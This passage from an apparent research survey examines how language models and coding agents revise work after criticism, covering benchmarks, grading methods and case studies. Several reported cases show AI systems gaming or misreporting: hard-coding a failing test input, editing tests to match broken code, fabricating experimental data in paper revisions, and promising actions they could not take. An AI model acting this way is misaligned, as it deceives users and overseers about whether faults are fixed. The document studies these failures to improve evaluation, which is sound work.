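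The check behind the 97.9% tested only whether a rewrite kept or dropped the verdict, so a softer "you're in the wrong" counted as the same verdict. The rewriting prompt asked for hedging, among other things, and language models often change how certain a statement sounds when they paraphrase it, as Belem and colleagues found with scientific claims. Some of the rewrites may therefore have weakened the judgment without reversing it.

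Asking a model for a kinder tone can also change its verdict. Isley and colleagues compared each model's judgment of a post in the poster's own words with its judgment of the same events told about a "Person A". A score of 0.5 means the point of view made no difference on balance, and a higher score means the model was more lenient towards the poster. Prompting the models to be more receptive raised the score from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models instead answered first and then revised only the manner of their answer, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies still became much more receptive.

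These participants said which reply they preferred and which they thought the poster would listen to. They weren't asked what they took the verdict to be, and *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gives reason to doubt that readers always notice a gentle correction. Its 300 participants rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply to a student who had mentioned them. Among English and German speakers, only replies that explicitly refuted the statement, without affirming it, reliably changed beliefs in the right direction. English speakers rated the statements as inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback, and only 46.7% even after explicit refutation. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect.

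Because the replies were long and on average only two or three lines contained any pushback, the researchers labelled individual phrases as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation. When a user asked for study materials or papers, 29.4% of replies mixed pushback with affirmation, which a single label for the whole reply would hide.

### Fifteen apologies and no working fix

Real conversations can go on much longer than the four turns in the study by Alnasser and colleagues. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, collected the complete chat histories of 36 American undergraduates from December 2022 to January 2024. In one conversation of 91 turns, a student was trying to work out which input numbers a loop in an assembly program expected. The student tried a sequence that followed from ChatGPT's explanation of the loop and reported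 that "all these dont work". ChatGPT apologised and went through the logic again, but the student's next attempt also failed. ChatGPT apologised in fifteen turns altogether without producing a working fix, and the student gave up.

The same student had a very different experience when ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11. The student asked, "isnt it 12.167?", and ChatGPT apologised and corrected the figure in one turn. It apologised in almost the same words in both conversations. Ammari and colleagues distinguish three grades of apology: one with a correction, one that concedes the error but leaves it in place, and one repeated as a reflex.

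Counting apologies can't separate these grades. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same chats, reports that "I apologize" appeared 415 times in 10,536 messages, but that number doesn't measure how many errors ChatGPT fixed. A count also misses failures without an apology. In another chat, ChatGPT wrongly told a student that a variable name in the programming language R can't begin with a dot. The student objected, "its fine its right", and ChatGPT took this as praise and thanked the student.

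The chats come from early versions of ChatGPT, so they can't show how often current models behave this way. The assembly case is also a problem for the coding scheme. ChatGPT kept offering new readings of the loop between apologies, and a coder looking only at the claims might well have marked several as modified or replaced. The evidence that the fault was still there came from the student, who had tried the numbers.

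## Testing whether the revision meets the criticism

The student in the assembly conversation knew the fault was still there because the numbers didn't work. Researchers build the same kind of check into benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The model makes a first attempt, and a grader marks it against a list of criteria, often called a rubric. The model then gets criticism about the criteria it failed and writes a revision. The grader marks the revision against every criterion, including those the criticism didn't mention.

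The second grading separates issue resolution from regression, while an overall score would mix them. For example, a revision that corrects the treaty's date but no longer mentions Portugal can get the same overall score as the draft.

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) define a rate for each result. They tested "deep research agents", which search the web and write long reports with citations.

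incorporation rate = (criteria named in the feedback that the revision fully meets) / (criteria named in the feedback)

break rate = (criteria that the revision meets less well than the draft did) / (criteria that the draft met at least in part)

When a simulated user pointed out one missing item, the five agents added it in 90 to 94% of cases, but their revisions failed 24 to 39% of the criteria that the earlier versions had met. When the user asked only for a change of format, such as bullet points or a short summary, the revisions still failed 14 to 28% of those criteria. Some of these failures may be grading noise, since an LLM judge can grade the same passage differently the second time.

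### What feedback adds to another try

*Seq@K* applies this design to 16 models on seven existing benchmarks, which cover instruction following, specialist knowledge, medicine, research reports and code. Its score is a counterpart to Pass@K, the usual score for repeated attempts:

Pass@K = (1/N) Σᵢ E[ max V(Yₜ) ], with each attempt Yₜ drawn from π( · | xᵢ)

Seq@K = (1/N) Σᵢ E[ max V(Yₜ) ], with each attempt Yₜ drawn from π( · | xᵢ, Hₜ₋₁)

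Here N is the number of tasks, xᵢ is the i-th task, π is the model, and V is 1 if an attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The maximum is over attempts 1 to K, so it is 1 if any of them passes. H is the history of earlier attempts and the feedback on each. The two scores therefore differ only in the input the model gets before it tries again.

Feedback comes in three modes. Binary feedback indicates only that the model's attempt failed. Raw verifier feedback is the grader's output, such as a failed test or the verdict on each rubric item. In the third mode, another model, or the same one in a second role, writes a critique, with or without access to the rubric.

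How much each mode helps depends on the model. On HumanEval Pro, a set of Python tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 35.8% of tasks within five independent attempts (Pass@5), 61.7% with binary feedback and 97.5% when it saw the failed tests. Qwen3 Coder Flash solved 32.5% within five independent attempts, the same share with binary feedback and 45.8% when it saw the failed tests. The two models look nearly equal if compared only by Pass@5.

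Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, Pass@5 (success within five independent attempts) and Seq@5 (success within five attempts with feedback) had a rank correlation of 0.68. Much of that correlation comes from the first attempt, which is about equally likely to succeed under either protocol. For the gains from attempts two to five alone, the correlation between the two protocols was −0.08. The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31, and 11 of the 26 combinations gained nothing from extra independent attempts, so the data can't exclude a moderate relationship. But they give little reason to assume that a model with a high Pass@K also uses feedback well.

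*Seq@K* also measures criterion repair, the share of initially failed criteria that the best later attempt meets. The table pools results from five models on CLBench DKR, a benchmark of reasoning with specialist knowledge.

| What the model had before trying again | Failed criteria repaired | Passed criteria broken |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task (independent attempts) | 36.5% | 2.2% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they failed | 34.4% | 1.8% |
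| Its earlier answers and critiques from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% | 2.9% |
| Its earlier answers and critiques from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% | 2.1% |

Models met more than a third of the criteria they had failed when they tried again without any criticism, so a repair rate means little unless we know what a fresh attempt would have achieved. Critiques from a critic that lacked the rubric added almost nothing to that baseline. Those critiques may still have been sensible, since the measure covers only improvements that the rubric mentions.

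The low figures in the last column don't contradict the much higher break rates in the study by Chen and colleagues, because the two were measured differently. *Seq@K* compares the first attempt with the best later one and doesn't count regressions in the others, while Chen and colleagues graded the next revision. Their measure is closer to the situation of a user who gets one revision.

Both Pass@K and Seq@K end a task as soon as an attempt passes, so they can't measure whether a model would damage a fully correct answer if someone criticised it.

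### Revisions that leave the fault in place

*Seq@K* measures how often a revision did what the feedback asked. Claude Opus 5.5 listed the requests in each piece of feedback and judged whether the next attempt met them. It had to quote evidence and wasn't told which model had written the attempt or whether the attempt had passed. Of 842 revisions, 22% met none of the requests, 34% met at least one fully or in part, and 44% met them all. A second model assigned the same category in 80% of a sample, with a kappa of 0.73, but kappa was only 0.53 on the DKR tasks. No people labelled these revisions, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

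Revisions that change nothing are the easiest failures to find. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its coding revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Checking for an edit-distance ratio of 0 would catch all of these.

It wouldn't catch a model that talks about the fault without fixing it. In one task, the tests called a function named "any_account_below_zero", a name that appeared only in the feedback. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted the same code three times. In its fourth attempt, it remarked on the naming mismatch and attributed it to a copy-paste error in the task, but kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was identical to its first.

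The failure in the netball case is harder to detect because the text changed each time and the decision to refuse was right from the start. DeepSeek V4 Pro was playing a strength-training coach for women aged 18 to 70. A 20-year-old who played on a men's netball team asked for a chest training plan, and the model refused, as the rubric required. But the rubric also required the model to give the user's gender explicitly as the reason, and the model gave the netball team instead. After each round of feedback it reworded the refusal but kept the same reason, so it failed all five attempts.

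The model refused every time, so comparing its decisions would reveal no fault, while a word count would show many changes. Only a criterion about the model's reason for refusing shows that the revisions were cosmetic. The critic knew the rubric but gave its feedback as questions, so the model may not have understood what was missing.

Other revisions fix one fault but introduce another. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast package under 18 requirements, including one against damaging generalisations about groups and another against trying to fix content that raised serious ethical concerns. Its five attempts failed four, three, two, one and one requirements respectively. The fifth failed the requirement against fixing serious problems because it proposed rewrites for the generalisations, where the grader expected it to refer the problem to someone else. The first two attempts had also failed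 this requirement, but the third and fourth had met it. A count of failed requirements would show steady progress up to the fourth attempt and then no change, even though the fifth fixed the remaining fault and reintroduced an earlier one.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

A model may leave a fault in place because it can't find it or can't fix it. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes using 1,000 problems from 11 domains, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. Domain experts reviewed a sample of the items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate.

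Lee and colleagues gave 34 models up to five turns per problem. In self-refinement, the model got no feedback and decided when to stop. In guided refinement, it got feedback on the items it had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-refinement | Fifth turn, guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
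| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

For most of the larger models, finding the fault seems to have been the main difficulty. Lee and colleagues tested this by showing two models the complete checklist during self-refinement, without instructions on how to fix anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final pass rate rose from 31.3% to 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 4.6% to 48.2%. In another test, when the models were told about only half of the items, they fixed most of the faults in that half but made little progress on the rest.

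These models are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores no longer show what the best models can do. The contrast between the two conditions is more informative, and *Seq@K* found a similar contrast with newer models when it compared critics with and without the rubric.

Results are less encouraging when the feedback explains the error but withholds the answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer to each question, and a full solution when available, and had it advise a solver model. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the advice. Each solver had up to ten rounds of feedback on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

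Accuracy rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers compared it with the target accuracy of an ideal solver that incorporated all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best solvers stayed 15 to 25% below their targets. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they stayed 3 to 8% below.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, sort the errors that remained in Claude 3.7's final answers. On four benchmarks, between 62.8% and 100% of these errors followed clear and accurate feedback that Claude had failed to use. Most of the others followed poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels 96% of the time. The 100% figures need some caution because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and few were still unsolved.

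Jiang and colleagues call this failure "feedback resistance" and tested four explanations for it:

- **Confidence.** The average probability that a solver gave to the tokens of its first answer didn't predict its final accuracy on five-digit multiplication.
- **Familiarity.** Accuracy on questions about people and things showed no consistent link to how often their Wikipedia pages were viewed.
- **Complexity.** The number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little correlation with resistance.
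- **Particular questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, so a few unusually hard or faulty ones can't explain the result.

The cause is still unknown, and the word "resistance" suggests more than the evidence shows. It covers both solvers that repeat an answer despite the advice and solvers that interpret the advice correctly but can't do the arithmetic. There is some evidence of the first kind, since solvers often returned to the same one or two wrong options on multiple-choice questions instead of eliminating them. When Jiang and colleagues sampled 25 answers each round and discarded any the solver had already tried, accuracy improved but stayed below the target.

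The two studies' results may differ because their feedback required different kinds of revision. A failed checklist item often identifies something missing from the answer, which the model can add. A hint about a flawed derivation requires the model to redo the work from that point, and it can make another mistake.

### Whether models defend their own drafts

Another possible explanation is that models favor their own writing. They tend to rate it too highly when acting as judges, and they might reject good corrections for the same reason. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, looked for this effect and didn't find it.

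The researchers used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, and the researchers found an edit that, according to the program, fixed the fault without breaking any other instruction. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from a different family also decided whether to accept the edit, but in a new conversation with no sign of who had written the text.

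Across 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the verified fixes and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). Authors may be slightly more likely to accept corrections, but the data are also consistent with no difference.

Guey and Bougault chose four mid-tier models because the best models make too few errors on these tasks. The comparison also depends on how strict the other models were. Their rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they were judging, while the rates for models judging their own drafts all lay between 13.7% and 17.5%. And accepting a small edit is easier than writing a revision. The result makes pride of authorship an unlikely explanation where the faults are simple and checkable, but it is weak evidence about criticism of an argument or a style, where a model has more room to prefer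 its own version.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, attribute three failures to the usual way of revising, in which the model rewrites its whole answer. The model may spoil correct content, repeat its old answer despite the feedback, or apply the feedback and then make a new mistake in a later step. In the third case, for example, a model might correct the treaty's date to 1494 and then say it was signed two years before Columbus first crossed the Atlantic.

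Their remedy is to let the user edit the answer directly. The user corrects the wrong passage and deletes whatever depends on it, and the model continues from there. In tests on mathematics and general knowledge, GPT-5-mini simulated the user, with access to the correct solutions. All three models improved more this way than with ordinary feedback messages, and the method used 79.1% fewer tokens. On GPQA, Gemma 3 4B reached 53%, almost twice its score with ordinary messages.

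Choi and colleagues used logic puzzles to see where the improvement came from. Each puzzle is a grid in which every cell has one correct value, so a program can count the correct cells that survive a revision, the criticised cells that become correct, and the wrong cells the model fixes without being told. With ordinary feedback, the models spoiled a good deal of correct content in the first few turns, and later preserved more of it but acted on less of the feedback. Removing older turns from the conversation didn't solve the problem.

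Editing in place kept the models responsive in later turns and led them to make more corrections that the feedback hadn't mentioned. Early on, however, it sometimes preserved less correct content than ordinary messages did. The models had only four to eight billion parameters. The method also doesn't really test whether a model can make a correction, because the user has already made the first one. The method is most useful to someone who knows which sentence is wrong and what should replace it.

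### When new text isn't enough

Some criticism can't be met by rewriting. If a reviewer says that a paper never compares its method with an obvious alternative, the authors have to run the comparison. A model could instead report a comparison it never ran, with plausible numbers, and a grader who saw only the text might mark the criticism as met.

*Can AI Revise Research Papers with Human Review Feedback?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReviseBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can understand a paper, carry out experiments and write up the changes that reviewers asked for. The final version by each paper's original authors serves as the human baseline, and a companion platform compares revised papers in pairs. Even the strongest models tested won fewer than 10% of comparisons with the human experts. Luo and colleagues report that some revisions were merely incremental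 or unprofessional, and that some may have contained fabricated data.

A low win rate doesn't measure how many of the reviewers' points the models addressed, since a revision can address several and still be worse than the authors' version. Fabricated data is a more serious problem for testing. A made-up result changes a paper's claims, so the revision would count as substantive in a claim-by-claim comparison, and the result may be exactly what the reviewer requested. Someone has to check the code and the experiment's records to find out whether the criticism has been met.

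In an earlier study, *ARIES*, D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023) found a milder version of the same problem. They matched reviewers' comments on computer science papers with the edits the papers' authors made in response, then had GPT-4 write edits for such comments. GPT-4's edits often succeeded on the surface, but they tended to follow the wording of a comment rather than its intent, and they had less technical detail than the authors' edits. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a grader that only checks for the comment's words would still reward this behaviour.

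### How a revision can pass without a real correction

The simplest way to satisfy a criterion is to add a token phrase. In the netball case, one clause about the user's gender would have met the failed criterion, whether or not the rest of the refusal made sense. This may be enough when the criterion is about including a fact. But checking for an added phrase is a poor test of whether a model has reconsidered an argument, because the phrase can contradict the reasoning around it. Criteria about how the parts of an answer fit together are harder to satisfy with a token phrase, but also harder to grade consistently.

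Feedback can also leak the answer. Lee and colleagues derived most of their checklists from reference answers, so a failed item may reveal much of what the model should write. In the coding tasks of *Seq@K*, detailed feedback includes up to two failed tests with their expected outputs. The prompt includes an instruction not to hard-code those cases, and the remaining tests offer some protection if the model does so anyway. Jiang and colleagues mask the final answer but leave the intermediate steps, which may make the last step easy. On a multiple-choice question, even feedback that only marks an answer wrong rules out an option.

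Useful criticism has to contain information, so some leakage of the answer is unavoidable. If a user says "it was 1494", a model that copies the date has made the right revision, but researchers shouldn't treat this as evidence that the model could have found the correction itself. They therefore need separate scores for revisions that follow feedback that supplies the correction, feedback that locates the fault, and feedback that only reports failure.

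The grader is another possible source of error. GPT-4.1 marked all the checklists in *RefineBench*, and language models graded most of the non-coding tasks in *Seq@K*. In the podcast case, the grader became more lenient about one requirement in later attempts, so part of the apparent progress may have come from the grading. Judges can also prefer one revision to another because of style or something else unrelated to the criticism.

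One alternative is to ask the person who made the criticism. In *KIWI*, Xu, Lo and colleagues (2024) had researchers and students in language processing give models instructions for improving an answer, then rate each revision against those instructions. GPT-4 followed 59% of the instructions. In one session, the user asked for a shorter answer and got one, but complained that it no longer explained how gradient descent was involved. A check on length alone would have passed that revision. When GPT-4 judged revisions instead of the users, its accuracy was 12 percentage points below the level of agreement between people, even with ten examples.

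A program won't change its verdict on the same revision, as a judge might, but it checks only what someone has written into it. In the study by Guey and Bougault, a model rejected a verified fix to a limerick because the fix, which added the required name, spoiled the rhyme scheme. The program had no rule about rhyme, so the study counted the model as having rejected a good correction.

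## Testing revisions of code and of actions

Revisions to code are easier to check than revisions to prose because code can be run. A tester can give the draft and the revision the same inputs and compare the results, without judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Whether the revision appears substantive still depends on which inputs the tester chooses.

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the last index of a list. Python numbers list positions from 0, so the last index of [4, 7, 9] is 2. The model writes a function that returns the length of the list, which is 3:

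```python
def last_index(items):
    return len(items)
```

The user points out the mistake, and a test on [4, 7, 9] fails. The model could rename the variable and add a comment about the error:

```python
def last_index(values):
    # Subtract one to avoid an off-by-one error
    return len(values)
```

It could subtract one:

```python
def last_index(items):
    return len(items) - 1
```

Or it could add a special case for the list in the failing test:

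```python
def last_index(items):
    if items == [4, 7, 9]:
        return 2
    return len(items)
```

| Check | Renaming and comment | Subtracting one | Special case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text diff | Two lines changed, one added | One line changed | Two lines added |
| Syntax-tree diff, ignoring names | No change | Subtraction added | Condition added |
| Visible test on [4, 7, 9] | Fails | Passes | Passes |
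| Hidden tests on other lists | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Draft and revision run on generated lists | Same result on all | Different result on all | Same result, except on [4, 7, 9] |

The text diff makes the correct revision look like the smallest change. A syntax-tree diff compares the structure of the two programs and discards comments. If it also ignores names, it correctly shows that the first revision changed nothing. But neither this diff nor the visible test shows whether the other two revisions work. Hidden tests, which the model hasn't seen, catch the special case.

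Differential testing runs both versions on many generated inputs and reports where their results differ. Random lists will almost never include [4, 7, 9], so the tester should add the input from the complaint. The three revisions then give three different patterns. Differential testing detects any change in results, whether or not the new result is correct. A revision that returned the length plus one would also differ from the draft on every list, so the tester also needs a trusted version to compare with. Even then, someone has to decide what the function should do with an empty list, which has no last index and for which the correct-looking revision returns −1.

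The special case is a substantive revision because it changes the behaviour the user reported, but it doesn't resolve the issue for any other list.

### Rewriting more than the bug requires

A revision that subtracts one and adds fifty unnecessary lines could pass every test in the table. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, call this over-editing. They put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest fix in every case.

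One function had an off-by-one error that needed a one-line change. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 lines that validated the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Both its version and the one-line fix passed the same five tests. Among the models that passed on all five attempts, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

Zhu and colleagues measure the size of a repair relative to the smallest fix. If C is the buggy program, G the smallest fix and M the model's repair, then

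excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here d is the number of token edits divided by the token count of the longer version, ignoring comments. In the last-index example, the function's body has five tokens and the fix adds two, so d(G, C) is 2/7, or 0.29. A repair that also raises an error when the input is missing might add nine tokens, for a distance of 9/14, or 0.64, and an excess of about 0.36.

A second measure, added cognitive complexity, scores how much harder the program's branches and nesting are to follow than those of the smallest fix. The extra check in the example adds one point.

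How often a model fixed the code was only loosely related to how much it changed unnecessarily. GPT-5.5 High fixed 82.3% of the functions, but its average excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. When the prompt also asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and added complexity fell by 26.6%. The share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the models didn't need the extra code to fix the functions.

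The researchers also classified 530 of the most excessive repairs from five models. In 64.2%, the model had added broad checks or fallbacks, in 63.2% it had solved the task again instead of patching the existing solution, and in 34.7% it had changed the function's outputs or side effects. The last group is the most worrying, because other parts of a program may rely on the old behaviour and the tests didn't detect the change.

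Edit distance is more useful here than for detecting changed claims, because tests have already shown that the repair works and only its size is in question. When three developers compared pairs of repairs, the excess measure matched the majority view of which was easier to review in 94.8% of decided cases. Excess computed from line diffs or syntax trees ranked the repair methods in the same order. Still, a large edit isn't always unnecessary. In an audit of 100 large repairs, about 18% of those the annotator could classify were valid alternative fixes. Also, the smallest possible fix for a real bug is seldom known.

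### Patches that leave the cause in place

Real patches can pass tests in a similar way to the crude special case for [4, 7, 9]. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied patches by three coding tools for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. To check a patch, the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the previously passing patches failed.

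The researchers then had a language model write tests on which the tool's patch and the developers' patch would behave differently. This differential testing against a trusted version found differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. Many of the differences may be harmless. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. The tools date from early 2025 or before, so the rate may differ for current agents.

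One issue came from SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates raised an error saying that imaginary coordinates weren't allowed, because the check treated any unevaluated expression as an imaginary number. The developers corrected the check, while one tool's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. The error went away and the tests passed, but the library now accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

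An agent can find the right file and still miss the cause of a bug. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 issues that no agent had solved, though each needed only a simple patch. The top agents found the correct file every time, but in ten cases they patched a symptom or misjudged how far the fix should reach. For example, a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib doubled in resolution when it was reloaded from a saved copy. An agent changed the display code in four files, while the developers changed three lines in the code that saves the figure.

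The agents' fixes passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's tests, which check behaviour where the cause of the problem lies. A fix elsewhere might sometimes have been good enough for the user, so some of these failures may not mean that the reported problem remained.

*OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also lists cruder failures. Some patches change only comments, as the first revision of the last-index function did. Others fix one code path but leave an equivalent one broken, for example by correcting JSON output but not XML. Some alter the tests to match the broken program, which is a good reason to prevent the agent from editing the tests used to judge its patch.

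### Revising code after review

In code review, someone comments on proposed changes before they become part of a project. Studies of agents that revise their own code after review are easy to confuse with studies of people responding to an AI reviewer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers both, using 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. It reports that projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, a figure that mostly measures how people respond to AI criticism.

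When people reviewed agent-written code, a related code change directly followed the review in 17.5% of conversations, compared with 47.6% when the code was human-written. A change counted only if it addressed a comment and remained in the merged project. Two thirds of the conversations about agent-written code continued past the first round of human review, so the gap doesn't mean that agents ignored the other reviews. Projects may also have given agents different kinds of work than they gave people.

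In one of these conversations, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent promised to, but when the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, it replied that it couldn't create one. An annotator who read only the first reply would have recorded full agreement with the criticism.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) finds no significant difference between agent-written and human-written pull requests in the number of commits, lines or files that people and agents changed during revision. It also reports that agents often failed to keep documentation and comments consistent with the code.

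*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how twelve models revised code under controlled conditions, using 61 tasks in existing projects. New requirements arrived in stages, and a simulated user reported failures to meet requirements already stated. After each revision, tests checked the new behaviour, the earlier requirements and the project's original functions.

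Feedback on failures raised the share of tasks completed from 51.6% to 64.1%. But only 15.4% of the stages that had failed became fully correct within the two revisions allowed. In 20.9% of the cases where a model repaired the requirement in question, another stated requirement was still unmet. Of the requirements that had once been met, 11.4% failed at a later check.

Feng and colleagues also read the records of the failed runs. In 75.3% of those runs, the agent hadn't tried the program the way a user would, or had tested a substitute. For example, one agent's internal merge routine passed its own test while the live service kept using the old code.

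Review comments can also supply the tests. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns human comments into programs that check the revised code. One reviewer had warned that a function would crash on the input `[1]`, so the test requires the function to return `False` for that input. The benchmark grades AI reviewers by whether a coding agent can produce a passing revision from their comments, but the same tests could grade the coding agent.

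In another case, a reviewer asked for a text field without a length limit. Claude Code, acting as the reviewer, noticed the problem but suggested a higher limit, and the resulting revision failed the test. That result seems fair, but the test checks for the name "TextField" in the source code, so it would reject any other way of removing the limit and doesn't really test behaviour.

Passing a test once doesn't always show that a concern has been resolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a function that should reject quantities of zero or less but accepts −3. The first revision only reformats the line the reviewer commented on. The second rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, and the third rejects both. A later edit to a helper function then makes the function accept zero again. A test on −3 alone would pass from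 the second revision onwards and miss both versions that accept zero.

Alenezi simulated code revision histories for 441 review comments. A rule that counted a comment as resolved once its line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the states where the fault was still present. Rerunning three tests per comment whenever the relevant code changed reduced this to 11% and caught 80.4% of the faults that came back. Because the histories are synthetic, the figures show that the rule is weak but don't measure how often it fails in real projects.

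### Repair loops that break working programs

Many coding agents write code, run tests and revise in a loop. If the loop continues after the program works, a later revision can break it again. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise 30 faulty functions three times in each of five runs. With current test results as feedback, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. The share that had been correct at some point rose to 85.3%, so scoring only the best attempt would have hidden the decline.

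If q is the share of programs that are already correct, a repair rate α and a damage rate β give:

change in q = (1 − q)α − qβ

Another revision does harm on average when q is greater than α / (α + β). In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrong and correct versions of 27 functions and let it leave the code unchanged. When given current test results, it repaired 120 of 135 wrong programs and broke 4 of 135 correct ones. At these rates, another revision does harm on average only when more than about 97% of the programs are already correct.

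The model broke 34 of 135 correct programs when the feedback on them came from an earlier, faulty version. If the repair rate stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 78%. In one function, a cipher should shift letters by 4, but the faulty version had shifted them by 12. Given the correct program and an outdated error report, the smaller model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs.

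Some of the damage occurred without outdated reports. The larger model also broke 17 of 135 correct programs after reading neutral text of the same length. The smaller model was counted as breaking five correct programs when given current results, but in all five cases it replied that it was done and included no code. A loop that kept the last working version would have avoided those failures. A stricter policy of this kind eliminated the damage in another test, but the number of wrong programs repaired also fell, from 100 to 93 of 135.

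Even up-to-date feedback can mislead an agent if it comes from bad tests. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests and a second agent revises its code in response. Without these tests, the second agent resolved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues. It resolved 57.3% with tests written by the original test agent and 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6-sol.

Functional tests can also miss new security flaws. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly tried to improve ten secure programs. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds, though the experiment covered only ten programs and one old model. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studies repairs to code that configures servers and networks, and reports a security regression rate of 24.8% across repair steps. Later revisions reversed 36.6% of the 2,639 regressions, so the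 number that remain depends partly on when revision stops.

### Undoing an action

An agent can also make mistakes that aren't in a text or program, such as paying someone twice. The equivalent of a revision is another action, for instance getting the money back. Checking the account, rather than comparing messages, will show whether the agent has done this.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, built such a test from mistakes that agents had made in three simulated environments: τ²-bench, where agents serve telecom and banking customers; BFCL, which has scripted requests to software tools; and AppWorld, which simulates personal apps. The researchers saved the state right after each of 129 errors and had other agents resume from there. These agents got either no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of the error, or a repair plan. Twelve models produced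 5,760 runs.

Dokme and colleagues scored separately whether the agent corrected the error, told the user, and completed the original task. For a complete recovery, the agent had to correct the error and complete the task without damaging protected data. When the test included a simulated user, the agent also had to disclose the error, follow the rules and make no false claims.

Task success alone would have been a misleading measure, because 40 of the 84 successful AppWorld runs left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place. Correcting the error was not enough for recovery either. With a repair plan, Llama 3.3 70B corrected ten τ²-bench errors but completed no recoveries, because it never met the user's goal.

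Models also disclosed errors without repairing them. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 11 of the 18 τ²-bench runs where the error had a known fix (61%), but corrected none. The plan had already described the error and reminded agents to get consent where necessary, so acknowledging the error was much easier than fixing it. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user in 74% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%.

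Telling most models that there was an error, or where it was, made little difference. Across all models in τ²-bench, corrections in 455 runs rose from 9 without help to 11 with a notice of the error and 14 with its location, then to 54 with a plan. GPT-6.1-sol, however, made more corrections with each level of help. Across the environments in which it ran, it recovered completely in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a plan.

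Before testing the agents, the researchers found a working fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 had none, and couldn't determine whether the other 57 were fixable. On the τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix, the best model recovered completely in 54% of runs with a plan. Most agents were continuing from another model's mistake, which may differ from revising their own.

In 84 of the BFCL runs with a plan, the model corrected the error, but in 13 of those it later undid the correction.

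## Checking whether reflection changes the reasoning or the answer

Reasoning models write a long trace of intermediate steps before they answer. These traces often contain passages such as "Wait, let me check that", in which the model appears to criticise its own work. A reader can test such a passage like any other revision, by comparing the answer before it with the answer after it.

### Following the answer through the trace

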